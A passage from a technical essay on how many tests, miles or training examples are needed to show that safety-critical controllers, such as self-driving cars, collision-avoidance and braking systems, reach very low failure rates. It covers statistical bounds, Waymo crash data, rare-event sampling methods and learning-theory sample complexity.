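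If the profile is wrong but no situation is more than *r* times as common in service as in the tests, the failure probability in service is at most *r* times the failure probability in the tests. The tester can allow for this by running 3*r*/*p* tests, so a possible tenfold error raises the number from 30,000 to 300,000. If the profile omits a situation that occurs in service, no value of *r* is large enough. Testing in real operation avoids the need to model the profile, which is one reason developers drive so many miles.

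The tester also has to know the right response in every test. For the collision-avoidance prototype, the tester can look it up in a table. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a harder case, a monitor that checks a self-driving car's plans and intervenes when one looks dangerous. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, that does not show that braking was necessary. To label the response right or wrong, an analyst has to model, from the recorded data, what would have happened without braking, including how other road users would have reacted.

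### Failure rates beyond the reach of testing

The best-known requirement in this field is that a civil airliner have fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per flight hour. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from a given system in 30 years.

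Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing to this kind of standard would take. A system with a failure probability of 10^-9 per ten-hour mission fails once in 10^10 hours on average. That is about 1.14 million years for a single unit, or 114 years for 10,000 units running in parallel. Demonstrating the rate at 95% confidence would take three times as long, with no failures.

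Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also considered whether developers could fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.00077 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the system less.

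Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a tester can predict after *t*₀ hours without a failure. If the tester had no prior knowledge of the failure rate, the probability of a further *t* hours without a failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t} .$$

Setting *t* equal to *t*₀ gives one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure, so a billion hours of testing are needed to support a claim of even odds for the next billion.

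These arguments are about hours of operation, and they remain sound for a system that can only be tested in real time. If a system acts on separate demands, simulations of those demands can run in parallel. Three billion simulated encounters of one second each would take 95 years on one processor, but about three and a half days on 10,000. Butler and Finelli recognised that their conclusion might not apply to a system with rare demands and very short tests. They doubted that many real-time systems would meet those conditions, partly because checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

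With enough computing power, the simulator's accuracy becomes the greater obstacle. If the simulator does not reproduce a failure that would occur in one real encounter in a million, three billion simulated passes are not useful evidence for a real failure rate of 10^-9.

### The cost of a failure

The 3/*p* rule assumes a perfect run. If the controller fails once, the tester can leave it unchanged and keep testing. Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, give a formula from which the extra effort follows. For a tester who starts out regarding all failure rates as equally plausible, the confidence that the rate is below *p* after *k* failures in *n* tests is

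$$1 - e^{-np} \sum_{i=0}^{k} \frac{(np)^i}{i!} .$$

With no failures this is 1 − e^(−*np*), which reaches 95% when *np* is 3, so it agrees with the earlier rule. Each failure raises the required value of *np*:

| Failures | Required *np* | Tests to show *p* < 10^-4 | Miles to show fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 30,000 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 47,400 | 435 million |
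| 2 | 6.30 | 63,000 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 77,500 | 711 million |

The first failure thus adds about 17,500 tests at a target of 10^-4. Repairing the fault would add more, because the repaired controller is a new system and, on test evidence alone, needs 30,000 passes of its own. These tests matter for a neural network because nobody can fix it by correcting a single line of code, and retraining may change its response to inputs that the old version handled well. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary software, where a bad fix can increase the failure rate by any amount. Even so, an operator can hardly leave a known dangerous fault in place to avoid the extra tests.

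### 275 million miles

The last column of the table uses the road death rate from the best-known calculation of this kind. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove themselves. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as a test gives *p* = 1.09 × 10^-8, and

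$$n = \frac{2.996}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years. (Treating every mile as independent is generous, since neighbouring miles share the same car, road and weather.)

That distance is enough only if there are no deaths, and cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have just a 5% chance of that. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that cars with a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing that they are safer. For a 5% improvement, the distance is 215 billion miles. Claims about more frequent events take far less driving. For example, 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that the injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

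Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has come very close to the lowest of the figures for deaths, 275 million miles. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) reported a total of 127 million at the end of September 2025, so the fleet averaged 16 million miles a month between those dates. At that pace, it would have passed 275 million about a week into July.

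Waymo's miles come from cities where it already carries passengers, so they don't refute Kalra and Paddock's argument that developers could not drive that far before offering the cars to the public.

The miles also do not yet demonstrate a death rate below 1.09 per 100 million miles. Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries. They show 55 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. The count includes crashes that were not Waymo's fault. If one person died in those three crashes, demonstrating the lower death rate would take 435 million miles. If three people died, it would take 711 million.

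The evidence on serious crashes as a group is much stronger. With three events, the upper limit in the table is 7.75 crashes over the distance driven, less than a seventh of the 58 expected from human drivers. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people typically report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the underlying rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

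All these comparisons depend on the human benchmark. Waymo's benchmark is about one crash involving death or serious injury per 5 million miles, for passenger vehicles on the kinds of streets its cars use, adjusted for where in each city they drive. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, used New York taxis, which had seven critical crashes in about 941 million miles, or one per 134 million. They calculated that a self-driving fleet would need 401 million miles without such a crash to match the taxis at 95% confidence. Different definitions of a serious crash probably explain much of the gap, but a developer who could choose either benchmark could change the conclusion.

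Software updates also weaken the evidence, because the 3/*p* rule applies to one fixed controller. More than half of Waymo's miles date from the nine months to June 2026. Suppose a fleet drives 16 million miles a month and receives new driving software every month. One month without a death only rules out rates above about 19 deaths per 100 million miles, 17 times the human rate. Older miles can still count, but only with an argument, based on more than mileage, that the new version is at least as safe as the old one.

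### How prior evidence enters

An assessor usually knows something about a controller before testing starts, perhaps from an earlier version or from the record of the team that built it. In Bayesian inference, the assessor expresses this knowledge as a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then uses the test results to raise the probability of the rates that fit them best.

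A claim of a very low failure rate depends mostly on the assessor's prior belief. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, that belief can be equivalent to *b* hours of failure-free running, and after *t*₀ hours of testing without failure, the system has an even chance of running for another *b* + *t*₀ hours without failure. To claim an even chance of a million failure-free hours after testing for 1,000, the assessor must start with a belief equivalent to 999,000 hours.

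A complete prior distribution also contains far more detail than anyone can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference asks only for the beliefs that the assessor can defend, considers every prior distribution that agrees with them, and reports the least favourable result. Suppose the assessor can defend a single statement: with probability θ, the failure probability is at most ε. The claim to be supported is that it is at most *p*, where *p* is larger than ε. The least favourable prior places the whole of θ at ε, the worst value that the statement allows. It places the rest just above *p*, where the claim is false but tests have the most trouble revealing it. After *n* passes, the confidence in the claim is

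$$\frac{\theta (1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta (1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n} .$$

To be 95% sure that the failure probability is at most *p* = 10^-4, an assessor who is already 90% sure that it is at most 10^-5 needs about 8,300 passes, instead of the 29,956 that the simple rule requires. An assessor who starts only 50% sure needs about 32,700. This is more than the simple rule requires because the result is a probability that the controller meets the target, which the simple rule does not give. An assessor who cannot justify any prior belief cannot gain confidence from any number of tests.

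With the same 90% belief in a tenfold margin, a claimed failure rate of 10^-9 needs 830 million tests instead of 3 billion, which is still too many to run on the road or in flight.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method to the more practical question of how likely the system is to handle the next *m* demands without a failure. It also covers systems that have already failed. If the assessor is 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 10^-5 and the controller has passed 10,000 tests, its chance of handling the next 10,000 demands without a failure is 88% in the worst case, up from 81% before the tests.

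If the controller fails once during the tests, the guaranteed confidence drops to zero. The belief that the failure probability is at most 10^-5 allows it to be exactly zero, and the least favourable prior places the whole 90% there. A controller that can never fail could not have produced the observed failure, so that 90% is ruled out, leaving only the 10% about which the assessor has no defensible belief. An assessor who could also justify a lower limit, and was 90% sure that the failure probability lay between 10^-6 and 10^-5, would keep a guaranteed confidence of about 35%. Someone who plans for occasional failures therefore needs evidence about how low the failure probability can plausibly be, as well as how high.

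### What the failure log has to record

Salako and Muhammad (2026) model a driving monitor that can fail in two ways, by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Many operational logs record only that a failure happened, not which kind. They show that claims based on such logs can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to use the data conservatively.

For example, suppose the monitor is either good, with 90% probability, or bad. A good monitor raises nine false alarms and misses one danger in 100,000 decisions, while a bad one raises ten false alarms and misses ten dangers. The log contains four failures in 50,000 decisions.

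| What the log shows | Probability that the monitor is good |
|---|---|
| Four failures, type unknown | 98.8% |
| Two false alarms, two missed dangers | 91.5% |
| Four missed dangers | 11.8% |

A total of four failures is closer to what the good monitor would produce, so the coarse log raises confidence. But the two monitors differ mainly in how many dangers they miss, and the coarse log loses that evidence because it doesn't record the type of failure. Deciding what to record before testing begins avoids having to reconstruct the type of each failure later, which may be difficult or impossible.

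### Attempts to reduce the driving

Car makers derive their test distances in much the same way. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the calculation in ISO 21448, a standard for dangers that arise even when no component has broken. The standard's example is an automatic emergency brake that may stop the car for no reason. The developer divides the total distance people drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions to get the average distance between collisions. False braking must be rarer than these collisions, often by a safety factor, and a statistical model like the ones above converts that limit into a distance to drive.

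The required mileage depends heavily on which event is counted. Most false braking does not cause a collision, so treating every instance as if it did is cautious and requires more driving. A less cautious limit would require less driving, but the developer would then have to show how often false braking leads to harm.

Betschinske and colleagues point out that the same calculation would require an unfeasible test distance for cars that drive themselves without constant supervision. A draft international standard, ISO/TS 5083, instead suggests that cars whose driver only has to take over on request need about as much road testing as today's systems, which a driver must supervise constantly.

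They then reviewed the methods proposed for cutting the distance. The car supplier Continental funded this work. For each method, they asked whether the reduction in distance can be calculated, what could make the result invalid, which steps in the argument are missing, and whether the method works without access to the system's internals. Several methods showed promise, but every one had missing steps or other substantial weaknesses, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

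## Can tests aimed at likely failures reduce the number?

Almost every random test of a good controller ends in a pass, and each pass adds very little information. Liu and Feng (2022) call this the curse of rarity in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. It would affect even a controller with a single input, unlike the curse of dimensionality, which is the exponential growth in the number of cells as inputs are added. Driving has both problems, since crashes are rare and traffic takes many variables to describe.

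Rare failures matter even more when a tester wants to estimate the failure rate instead of putting an upper limit on it. Showing that the rate is below *p* takes about 3/*p* tests without a failure. Estimating a rate of *p* to within 10% at 95% confidence takes about 384 failures, which means running about 384/*p* random tests. For a failure probability of 10^-5, that is about 38 million tests.

### Sampling dangerous situations more often

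In importance sampling, the tester makes dangerous situations more common than they are in service, then weights each result to correct for this. If situation *x* has probability π(*x*) in the operational profile and *q*(*x*) in the tests, its weight is π(*x*)/*q*(*x*). After *n* tests, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(x_j)}{q(x_j)}\, f(x_j),$$

where *f*(*x_j*) is 1 if test *j* failed and 0 if it passed.

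Suppose an emergency brake controller fails on 1% of icy demands and never on dry roads, and that one demand in 1,000 is icy. Its failure probability is 10^-5, and 10,000 random tests would probably show no failures. If the tester makes half of the 10,000 tests icy, about 50 tests will fail. Ice is now 500 times as common as in service, so each failure counts as 1/500, or 0.002. The estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 10^-5, which matches the true probability. Estimating that probability to within 10% takes about 76,000 tests with this method, compared with 38 million random tests.

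The estimate is right on average as long as every situation in which the controller can fail has some chance of appearing in the tests. But the 500-fold saving depends on the tester knowing that ice is the problem. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that a badly chosen *q* can make the estimate less precise than plain random testing, even if it produces more failures.

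### Reaching a rare failure in steps

A tester who does not know where the failures are may still be able to measure how close each test came to one. Subset simulation uses such a score to break a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If *F*₁ is a mild near miss, *F*₂ a closer one that lies within *F*₁, and *F_L* the failure itself, then

$$p = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_L \mid F_{L-1}).$$

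For a collision-avoidance system, the steps could be:

1. Simulate 1,000 random encounters and find the 100 in which the aircraft passed closest. If all of these came within 2,000 feet, the probability of passing that close is about 0.1.
2. Make small random changes to those 100 encounters until there are 1,000 that stay within 2,000 feet. A rule for accepting or rejecting each change keeps their mix in line with the operational profile.
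3. Find the closest 100 of the new batch. If they came within 1,200 feet, the probability of passing that close is about 0.1 × 0.1.
4. Repeat until the aircraft collide.

Estimating a collision probability of 10^-6 takes six batches, or 6,000 simulations, and estimating one of 10^-9 takes nine batches. *SCARCE* (2026) gives the general rule that the number of simulations grows with the logarithm of 1/*p*, whereas in random testing it grows with 1/*p*. If all the simulations were independent, the six batches would give a standard error of about 23%, and random testing would need about 18 million runs to match it. The real error is larger because the altered encounters resemble the ones they came from.

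Multilevel splitting uses the same chain for systems that involve randomness during a run. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes the simplest version. Whenever a simulated run crosses the next threshold, the program saves the simulator's complete state and starts several copies from it with fresh randomness. In an adaptive version, the program sets the thresholds as it goes.

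Both methods have been used to study infrastructure. *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events* (2025) applies subset simulation to power grids that lose stability after a disturbance. For communication networks, *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) reports that splitting beats random simulation with the same amount of computation when the failure probability is 10^-3 or lower.

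The score is the weak point for learned controllers, because a neural network can fail without any near miss. *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025) explains that the estimate stays unbiased even with a rough score, but is more precise when the score tracks the failure more closely. The steering network that turned into a guardrail when the image became slightly darker had handled the brighter image correctly, so its distance from the guardrail in the brighter image would not have guided a search toward the failure.

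### What many inputs do to the weights

When inputs vary independently, the weight of a test is the product of one weight per input. The number of tests needed for a given precision is roughly proportional to the second moment of the weighted results, which is the average of their squares. For an input that follows a normal distribution, shifting the average by just 0.31 standard deviations multiplies the second moment of the weights by 1.1. If the tester does this to 100 inputs, the factor is

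$$1.1^{100} \approx 13{,}800 .$$

If those inputs are unrelated to the failure, this factor increases the number of tests without any benefit. In the braking example, shifting 100 irrelevant inputs in this way would raise the number of tests required from 76,000 to about a billion, 28 times as many as plain random testing requires.

One approach is to find the few directions in the input space that affect the outcome, as *A new gradient-free active subspace estimation method* (2026) proposes for simulators that take a lot of computation. Another is to change only a few inputs, as Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) did for highway traffic in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*. They reasoned that most crashes involve few vehicles, since crashes with one or two vehicles accounted for 91.5% of fatal injuries on US roads in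 2018.

Their program simulates traffic from recorded human driving. Once a second, it scores every possible manoeuvre of each surrounding vehicle by multiplying how often human drivers make it by how likely it is to cause a crash. If any vehicle scores above a threshold, the one with the highest score draws its next manoeuvre from a distribution that favours dangerous ones. The others drive normally, so only that vehicle's manoeuvres affect the weight. The program changed less than 2% of the manoeuvres around the car under test.

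Each test covered 400 metres. The number of tests needed for a given precision fell from 43.9 million to 87,400 (a factor of about 500) for a car that followed hand-written rules, and from 141 million to 23,200 (a factor of about 6,000) for a car trained by trial and error. Feng and colleagues also ran the ordinary simulation in full, and its crash rate agreed with the weighted results. This is good evidence that the method works, but only for dry highways in daylight, and the tests did not check whether the car detects its surroundings correctly.

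Estimating how likely a manoeuvre is to cause a crash is itself a learning problem, and the curse of rarity applies to it too. Dense reinforcement learning, which the same Michigan group introduced in 2023, removes the uneventful moments from the training data and connects the critical ones. In their earlier paper, Liu and Feng had explained why this helps. If only a share ρ of the data is critical and the rest adds only equally strong noise, discarding the rest reduces the variance of the training signal by a factor of at least 1/ρ. They add that near misses have to stay in the data, because crashes alone do not show what a successful escape looks like.

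The 2023 experiments used real cars on two Michigan test tracks, one urban and one highway, surrounded by virtual vehicles that the method had trained to behave dangerously. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reports a 99.99% reduction in test miles, a factor of 10,000, although its headline gives a factor of 1,000 for time and cost. A 99.99% reduction would cut Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to 27,500. But those miles would be driven among simulated drivers, so the result can be no better than the model of human driving.

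### When the sampler misses a way of failing

The Michigan method needs a stand-in for the car under test, because the tester usually does not know how the real car makes decisions. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, note that the real car may crash in situations that the stand-in handles safely. The tests then rarely include those situations, and the estimated crash rate can be too low. They instead use several stand-ins and adjust the share of each as results come in. In simulated overtaking, this took fewer tests than the 2021 method, but it only helps with failures that at least one stand-in shares.

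An estimate that is too low for this reason can look sound. Suppose an aircraft's controller fails in any gust from the left stronger than four standard deviations, or from the right stronger than three, with gusts following a normal distribution. A tester who knows only about the failures on the left centres the tests on a left gust of four standard deviations. The estimate settles at 3.2 × 10^-5, while the true failure probability is 1.4 × 10^-3, about 44 times higher. The right gusts that cause failure are at least seven standard deviations from the centre of the tests, so they turn up in only about one test in 800 billion.

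*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that in such cases the usual error estimate is very likely to give no warning. In the paper's experiment with two inputs and two failure regions, a simple form of importance sampling found only one region. Its estimate was about 50% too low, but its reported relative error was below 5%. The estimate from adaptive splitting was 30% to 40% too low.

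Their own method calculates an upper limit on the failure probability rather than an exact estimate. It assumes that any input more extreme than a failing one also fails, so each passed test shows that all milder inputs are safe. The program trains a neural network to separate passes from failures, then adjusts the network until it labels an input safe only if some passed test was at least as extreme. All other inputs form a region of possible failures. The program finds the most probable points in each part of that region and samples around all of them to estimate the region's probability. Because the region contains every real failure, its probability cannot be lower than the true failure probability.

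In one test, a simulated car followed a driver who changed acceleration every four seconds for a minute, which makes 15 inputs. Arief and colleagues report that checking for a crash rate below 10^-8 took 1,000 simulation runs and 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for random simulation.

The guarantee fails if the assumption is false, which may often be the case for learned controllers. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) call an autopilot "rational" if, whenever it passes a hard test, it also passes every easier one, which is essentially the same condition. They tested eight open autopilots for this and a related kind of consistency, and most fell short.

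A later version, in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022), uses the neural network's boundary without the cautious adjustment. It reached a relative error of 10% with 43 times fewer samples than random testing, and with over 600 times fewer for a network that reads traffic signs. However, the result is no longer an upper limit, so the method can again miss a failure region that the network has not learned.

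*Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) uses an imperfect predictor more safely, by keeping the tests random and using a neural network only to correct the estimate. Methods of this kind run the fast network on a huge number of inputs to find the failure rate it predicts, then run the real simulator on a smaller random sample to measure how far off that prediction is. The estimate is right on average however poor the network is. But for a kind of failure that the network doesn't predict, the method doesn't reduce the number of tests needed, because only a random test can reveal that failure.

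### Finding failures and estimating their rate

In the 2021 highway tests, the car trained by trial and error crashed in 4.6% of the dangerous simulations. In ordinary simulated traffic it crashed about once in 6 million tests, so without the weights the estimated crash rate would have been nearly 300,000 times too high. A developer who only wants crashes to study can ignore the weights. This kind of search, called falsification, can use any method that produces failures quickly, but the number of failures it finds does not indicate how often the system will fail in service.

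Harder tests are not always better, even for finding faults. Li and colleagues criticise methods in which another vehicle cuts in so abruptly that no car could avoid it, because a failure there is not evidence of a fault in the autopilot. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) describes a search over the complete paths of the surrounding vehicles, with a penalty for paths that differ too much from normal traffic.

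The same distinction underlies the car industry's argument about whether to accumulate miles or test chosen scenarios. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compares the two with a simple model. A car has one fault, and the developer runs a fixed number of tests and repairs the fault completely if any test triggers it. Mile-based testing draws situations at random from real driving. Scenario-based testing divides the ODD into types of situation and gives each type the same number of tests.

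For example, take 100 types and 1,000 tests, with a fault that causes failure in 10% of situations of one type:

| Share of driving made up by the faulty type | Failure probability before testing | Chance that random miles find the fault | Chance that ten tests per type find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.00001 | 1% | 65% |
| 20% | 0.02 | over 99.99% | 65% |

Testing chosen scenarios works better than driving random miles when the faulty scenario type makes up much less than 1% of driving, the share it would have if all types were equally common. Random miles work better when it makes up much more than 1%. If the fault is spread evenly over all types, chosen scenarios work better only if they trigger it more often than ordinary driving does. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is better in general.

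The table also shows that finding more faults doesn't necessarily make the car safer. In the first row, scenarios lower the expected failure probability by about six in a million more than random miles do. In the second, scenarios leave an expected failure probability of 0.7%, while random miles leave almost none. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults were so rare that each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation, so a team could repair many faults like that without users noticing.

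To get a failure rate from a scenario catalogue, the tester has to weight the results for each scenario type by how often that type occurs in service. That makes scenario testing a form of importance sampling, and it again requires the operational profile.

### Provable probabilistic safety

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) proposes using such estimates as the basis for putting robots, cars and aircraft into service. Its co-authors include Feng and Liu of the Michigan experiments. The paper defines provable probabilistic safety as a proof that the failure rate in the real operating environment is below a stated threshold. Developers then lower the threshold step by step as the system improves. The thresholds mentioned range from 10^-4 per item for a robot that handles objects to 10^-9 per flight hour for aircraft.

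They base their case on the weaknesses of the alternatives. A proof that the system never fails would be better, but they consider it infeasible for complex systems in open environments. Ordinary simulation is feasible, but it can underestimate the risk because the simulated system and surroundings differ from the real ones. A statistical proof allows some failures, so it has to establish less than an exhaustive one, but it still depends on an accurate simulator.

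Zhao and colleagues work through an example of checking a simulator against real roads. A car has 17 near misses in 500 situations on real roads, a rate of 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25%. They require 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points, but the results give only 83%. Doubling the number of simulations raises this to 91%. After the developers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 tests and just meets the requirement. A further 50,000 simulated tests then put the simulated near-miss rate between 2.7% and 3.0%.

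That narrow range is for the rate in the simulator. The check allowed a difference of two percentage points, so the rate on real roads could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 5%. The 500 road tests alone gave a range of 1.8% to 5.0%. The 50,000 simulations therefore add little information about the real rate without other evidence that the simulator is accurate, such as validated physical models, which Zhao and colleagues also call for.

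Near misses are at least common enough to compare between a simulator and road tests. If the failure probability is 10^-6 per test, 500 road tests will almost certainly contain no failures, so even a simulator that cannot reproduce the failure would match their failure count.

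## How much training data does a controller need as its inputs multiply?

The number of random tests needed to evaluate a fixed controller does not depend on how many inputs it has. Training, however, has to find a good controller among a huge number of candidates. A bad candidate can match every training example by luck, and the more candidates there are, the more likely it is that at least one will.

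Suppose a training program has *M* candidate rules, one of them correct, and picks any rule that agrees with all *n* examples. A rule that is wrong in a share *p* of cases agrees with all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that some rule at least this bad survives is therefore at most *M*(1 − *p*)^*n*, and keeping it below 5% takes about

$$n = \frac{\ln M + 3}{p}$$

examples. For a single rule, ln *M* is zero and this becomes the 3/*p* rule for tests.

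Suppose a controller reads 20 on/off signals and decides whether to raise an alarm. The signals have 2^20 combinations, and a rule can give either answer to each, so ln *M* is about 727,000. By this formula, 73 million examples are enough to learn a rule that errs at most 1% of the time, whereas checking a finished rule to that standard takes 299 passed tests. But if the developer knows that the right answer depends on only two of the signals, at most 3,040 candidate rules remain, and 1,100 examples are enough. Other ways of reducing the data needed also rely on assumptions about the task that rule out most candidates.

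### What the size of a network guarantees

A network's weights can take infinitely many values, so we cannot measure a class of networks by counting its members. Learning theorists instead use the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs to which a class of models can give every possible pattern of yes/no answers. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can split three suitably placed points in every possible way but cannot do this for any four points.

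If a network from a class with VC dimension *h* fits all *n* training examples, a standard theorem limits its error rate on new examples from the same source. With 95% confidence, the rate is at most

$$\frac{2}{n}\left[h \log_2\frac{2en}{h} + \log_2\frac{2}{0.05}\right].$$

A small network with five inputs, six layers of 50 neurons and one yes/no output has 13,101 adjustable parameters. The best general upper bounds on the VC dimension of such networks grow with the number of parameters times the number of layers, so 13,101 is a low estimate for *h*. Even with that estimate, guaranteeing an error rate below 1% takes 36 million training examples, and guaranteeing one below 10^-4 takes 5.5 billion. Random tests of the finished network could establish the same error limits with 299 and 29,956 passes, respectively.

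The guarantee is weaker for larger networks. For a network with a million weights and a million training examples, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at most 490%, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. The limit drops below 100% only at about twelve examples per weight. It is so high because the theorem must hold for any source of data, however irregular. Developers who need a usable guarantee are better off setting aside a set of random tests.

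### The classical rate

Most control tasks are more regular than that, because the right command usually changes gradually as the readings change. Statisticians describe this regularity with a smoothness parameter *s*. For *s* = 1, the function from readings to commands changes at a limited rate (a Lipschitz condition), and for *s* = 2 its slope also changes at a limited rate.

The classical result, which Charles Stone proved in 1982, appears in Nagler and Langer (2026), in *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions*. For a function of smoothness *s* with *d* inputs, learned from *n* noisy examples, the best achievable squared error falls as

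$$n^{-2s/(2s+d)} .$$

A simple method shows where this comes from when *s* = 1. The method divides the input space into cells of width *h* and predicts the average of the examples in each cell. A cell holds about *nh*^*d* examples, so noise contributes a squared error of about 1/(*nh*^*d*), while the function's variation within the cell contributes about *h*². Wider cells reduce the error from noise but increase the error from variation. The two errors balance when *h* is *n*^(−1/(2+*d*)), which gives a total squared error of about *n*^(−2/(2+*d*)).

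Halving the squared error therefore multiplies the data by 2^((2*s*+*d*)/2*s*):

| Inputs | Data to halve the error, *s* = 1 | Data to halve the error, *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 5 | 11 times | 4.8 times |
| 20 | 2,048 times | 64 times |
| 97 | 8 × 10^14 times | 40 million times |

Removing the noise barely reduces the data needed. A network that copies an exact table, as HCAS does, would still need 1,024 times as much data with 20 inputs and *s* = 1.

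*Factor Augmented Sparse Throughput Deep ReLU Neural Networks for High Dimensional Regression* (2022) points out that the error stops shrinking if the number of inputs grows as fast as log *n*, the natural logarithm of the number of examples, which is about 14 for a million examples. With 14 inputs and *s* = 1, going from one example to a million lowers the rate only to 18% of its initial value.

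The formula describes how quickly the error falls, but not how large it is to begin with. The constants in front can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Other factors can also matter. Nagler and Langer give an example with ten inputs and *s* = 1, where a factor of (log *n*)^4 in earlier guarantees for ordinary deep networks made the guaranteed error rise with more data until the dataset passed ten billion examples. In their own version, the guaranteed error falls from the third example onwards.

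### Linear systems

Control engineers often assume that the system is linear. If *x* is the list of state variables, such as speeds and temperatures, and *u* is the list of commands, then

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t ,$$

where *w* is random disturbance. The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is the controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared commands. It multiplies the state by a fixed matrix, so with 20 state variables and five commands it contains just 100 numbers.

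Lee, Ziemann and colleagues (2023), in *The Fundamental Limitations of Learning Linear-Quadratic Regulators*, studied how much a regulator learned from recorded data must cost beyond the ideal one. For *N* experiments of *T* steps each, with *d_x* state variables and *d_u* commands, the excess cost is at best proportional to

$$\frac{d_x d_u}{N T},$$

provided that certain properties of the system stay bounded as it grows. Earlier results show that a learner can match this rate when there are no more commands than state variables. Halving the excess cost then takes twice the data at any dimension, and doubling the number of state variables also takes twice the data to keep the same excess cost.

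The condition on the system excludes some important cases. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, proved that when a system has fewer commands than state variables, the data needed to learn to control it can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. This can happen in chains, where a command moves one variable, which moves the next, and so on. Suppose each link passes on half the signal. After ten links about a thousandth remains, and detecting it in noise of a fixed size takes about a million times as many measurements as detecting the original would. *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (2021) notes that stronger commands could replace the extra measurements, but their energy would have to grow exponentially, which few plant operators would allow.

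Tsiamis and colleagues also found that the data requirement is at most exponential in the controllability index, which is the number of time steps that the commands need to reach every state variable. This bound requires some further conditions that keep the links from becoming arbitrarily weak. A power station with hundreds of state variables could still be easy to learn if its actuators reach all of them within a few steps.

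### Functions built from small pieces

Nonlinear tasks can also be manageable if they break down into steps that each depend on only a few numbers. In the simplest case, the output is a sum of functions that each depend on one input. The error then falls at the same rate as it would with a single input, so halving it takes 2.8 times the data however many inputs there are.

*New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives a more general result for functions built in several stages, in which the rate depends on the largest number of inputs to any one piece. Nagler and Langer also let the pieces differ in smoothness, and found that the hardest piece, the one with the highest ratio of dimension to smoothness, determines the rate. Suppose the right command for the electricity grid with 97 readings can be computed in steps that each use three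 numbers and have smoothness 1. Halving the error would then take 5.7 times the data instead of 8 × 10^14 times.

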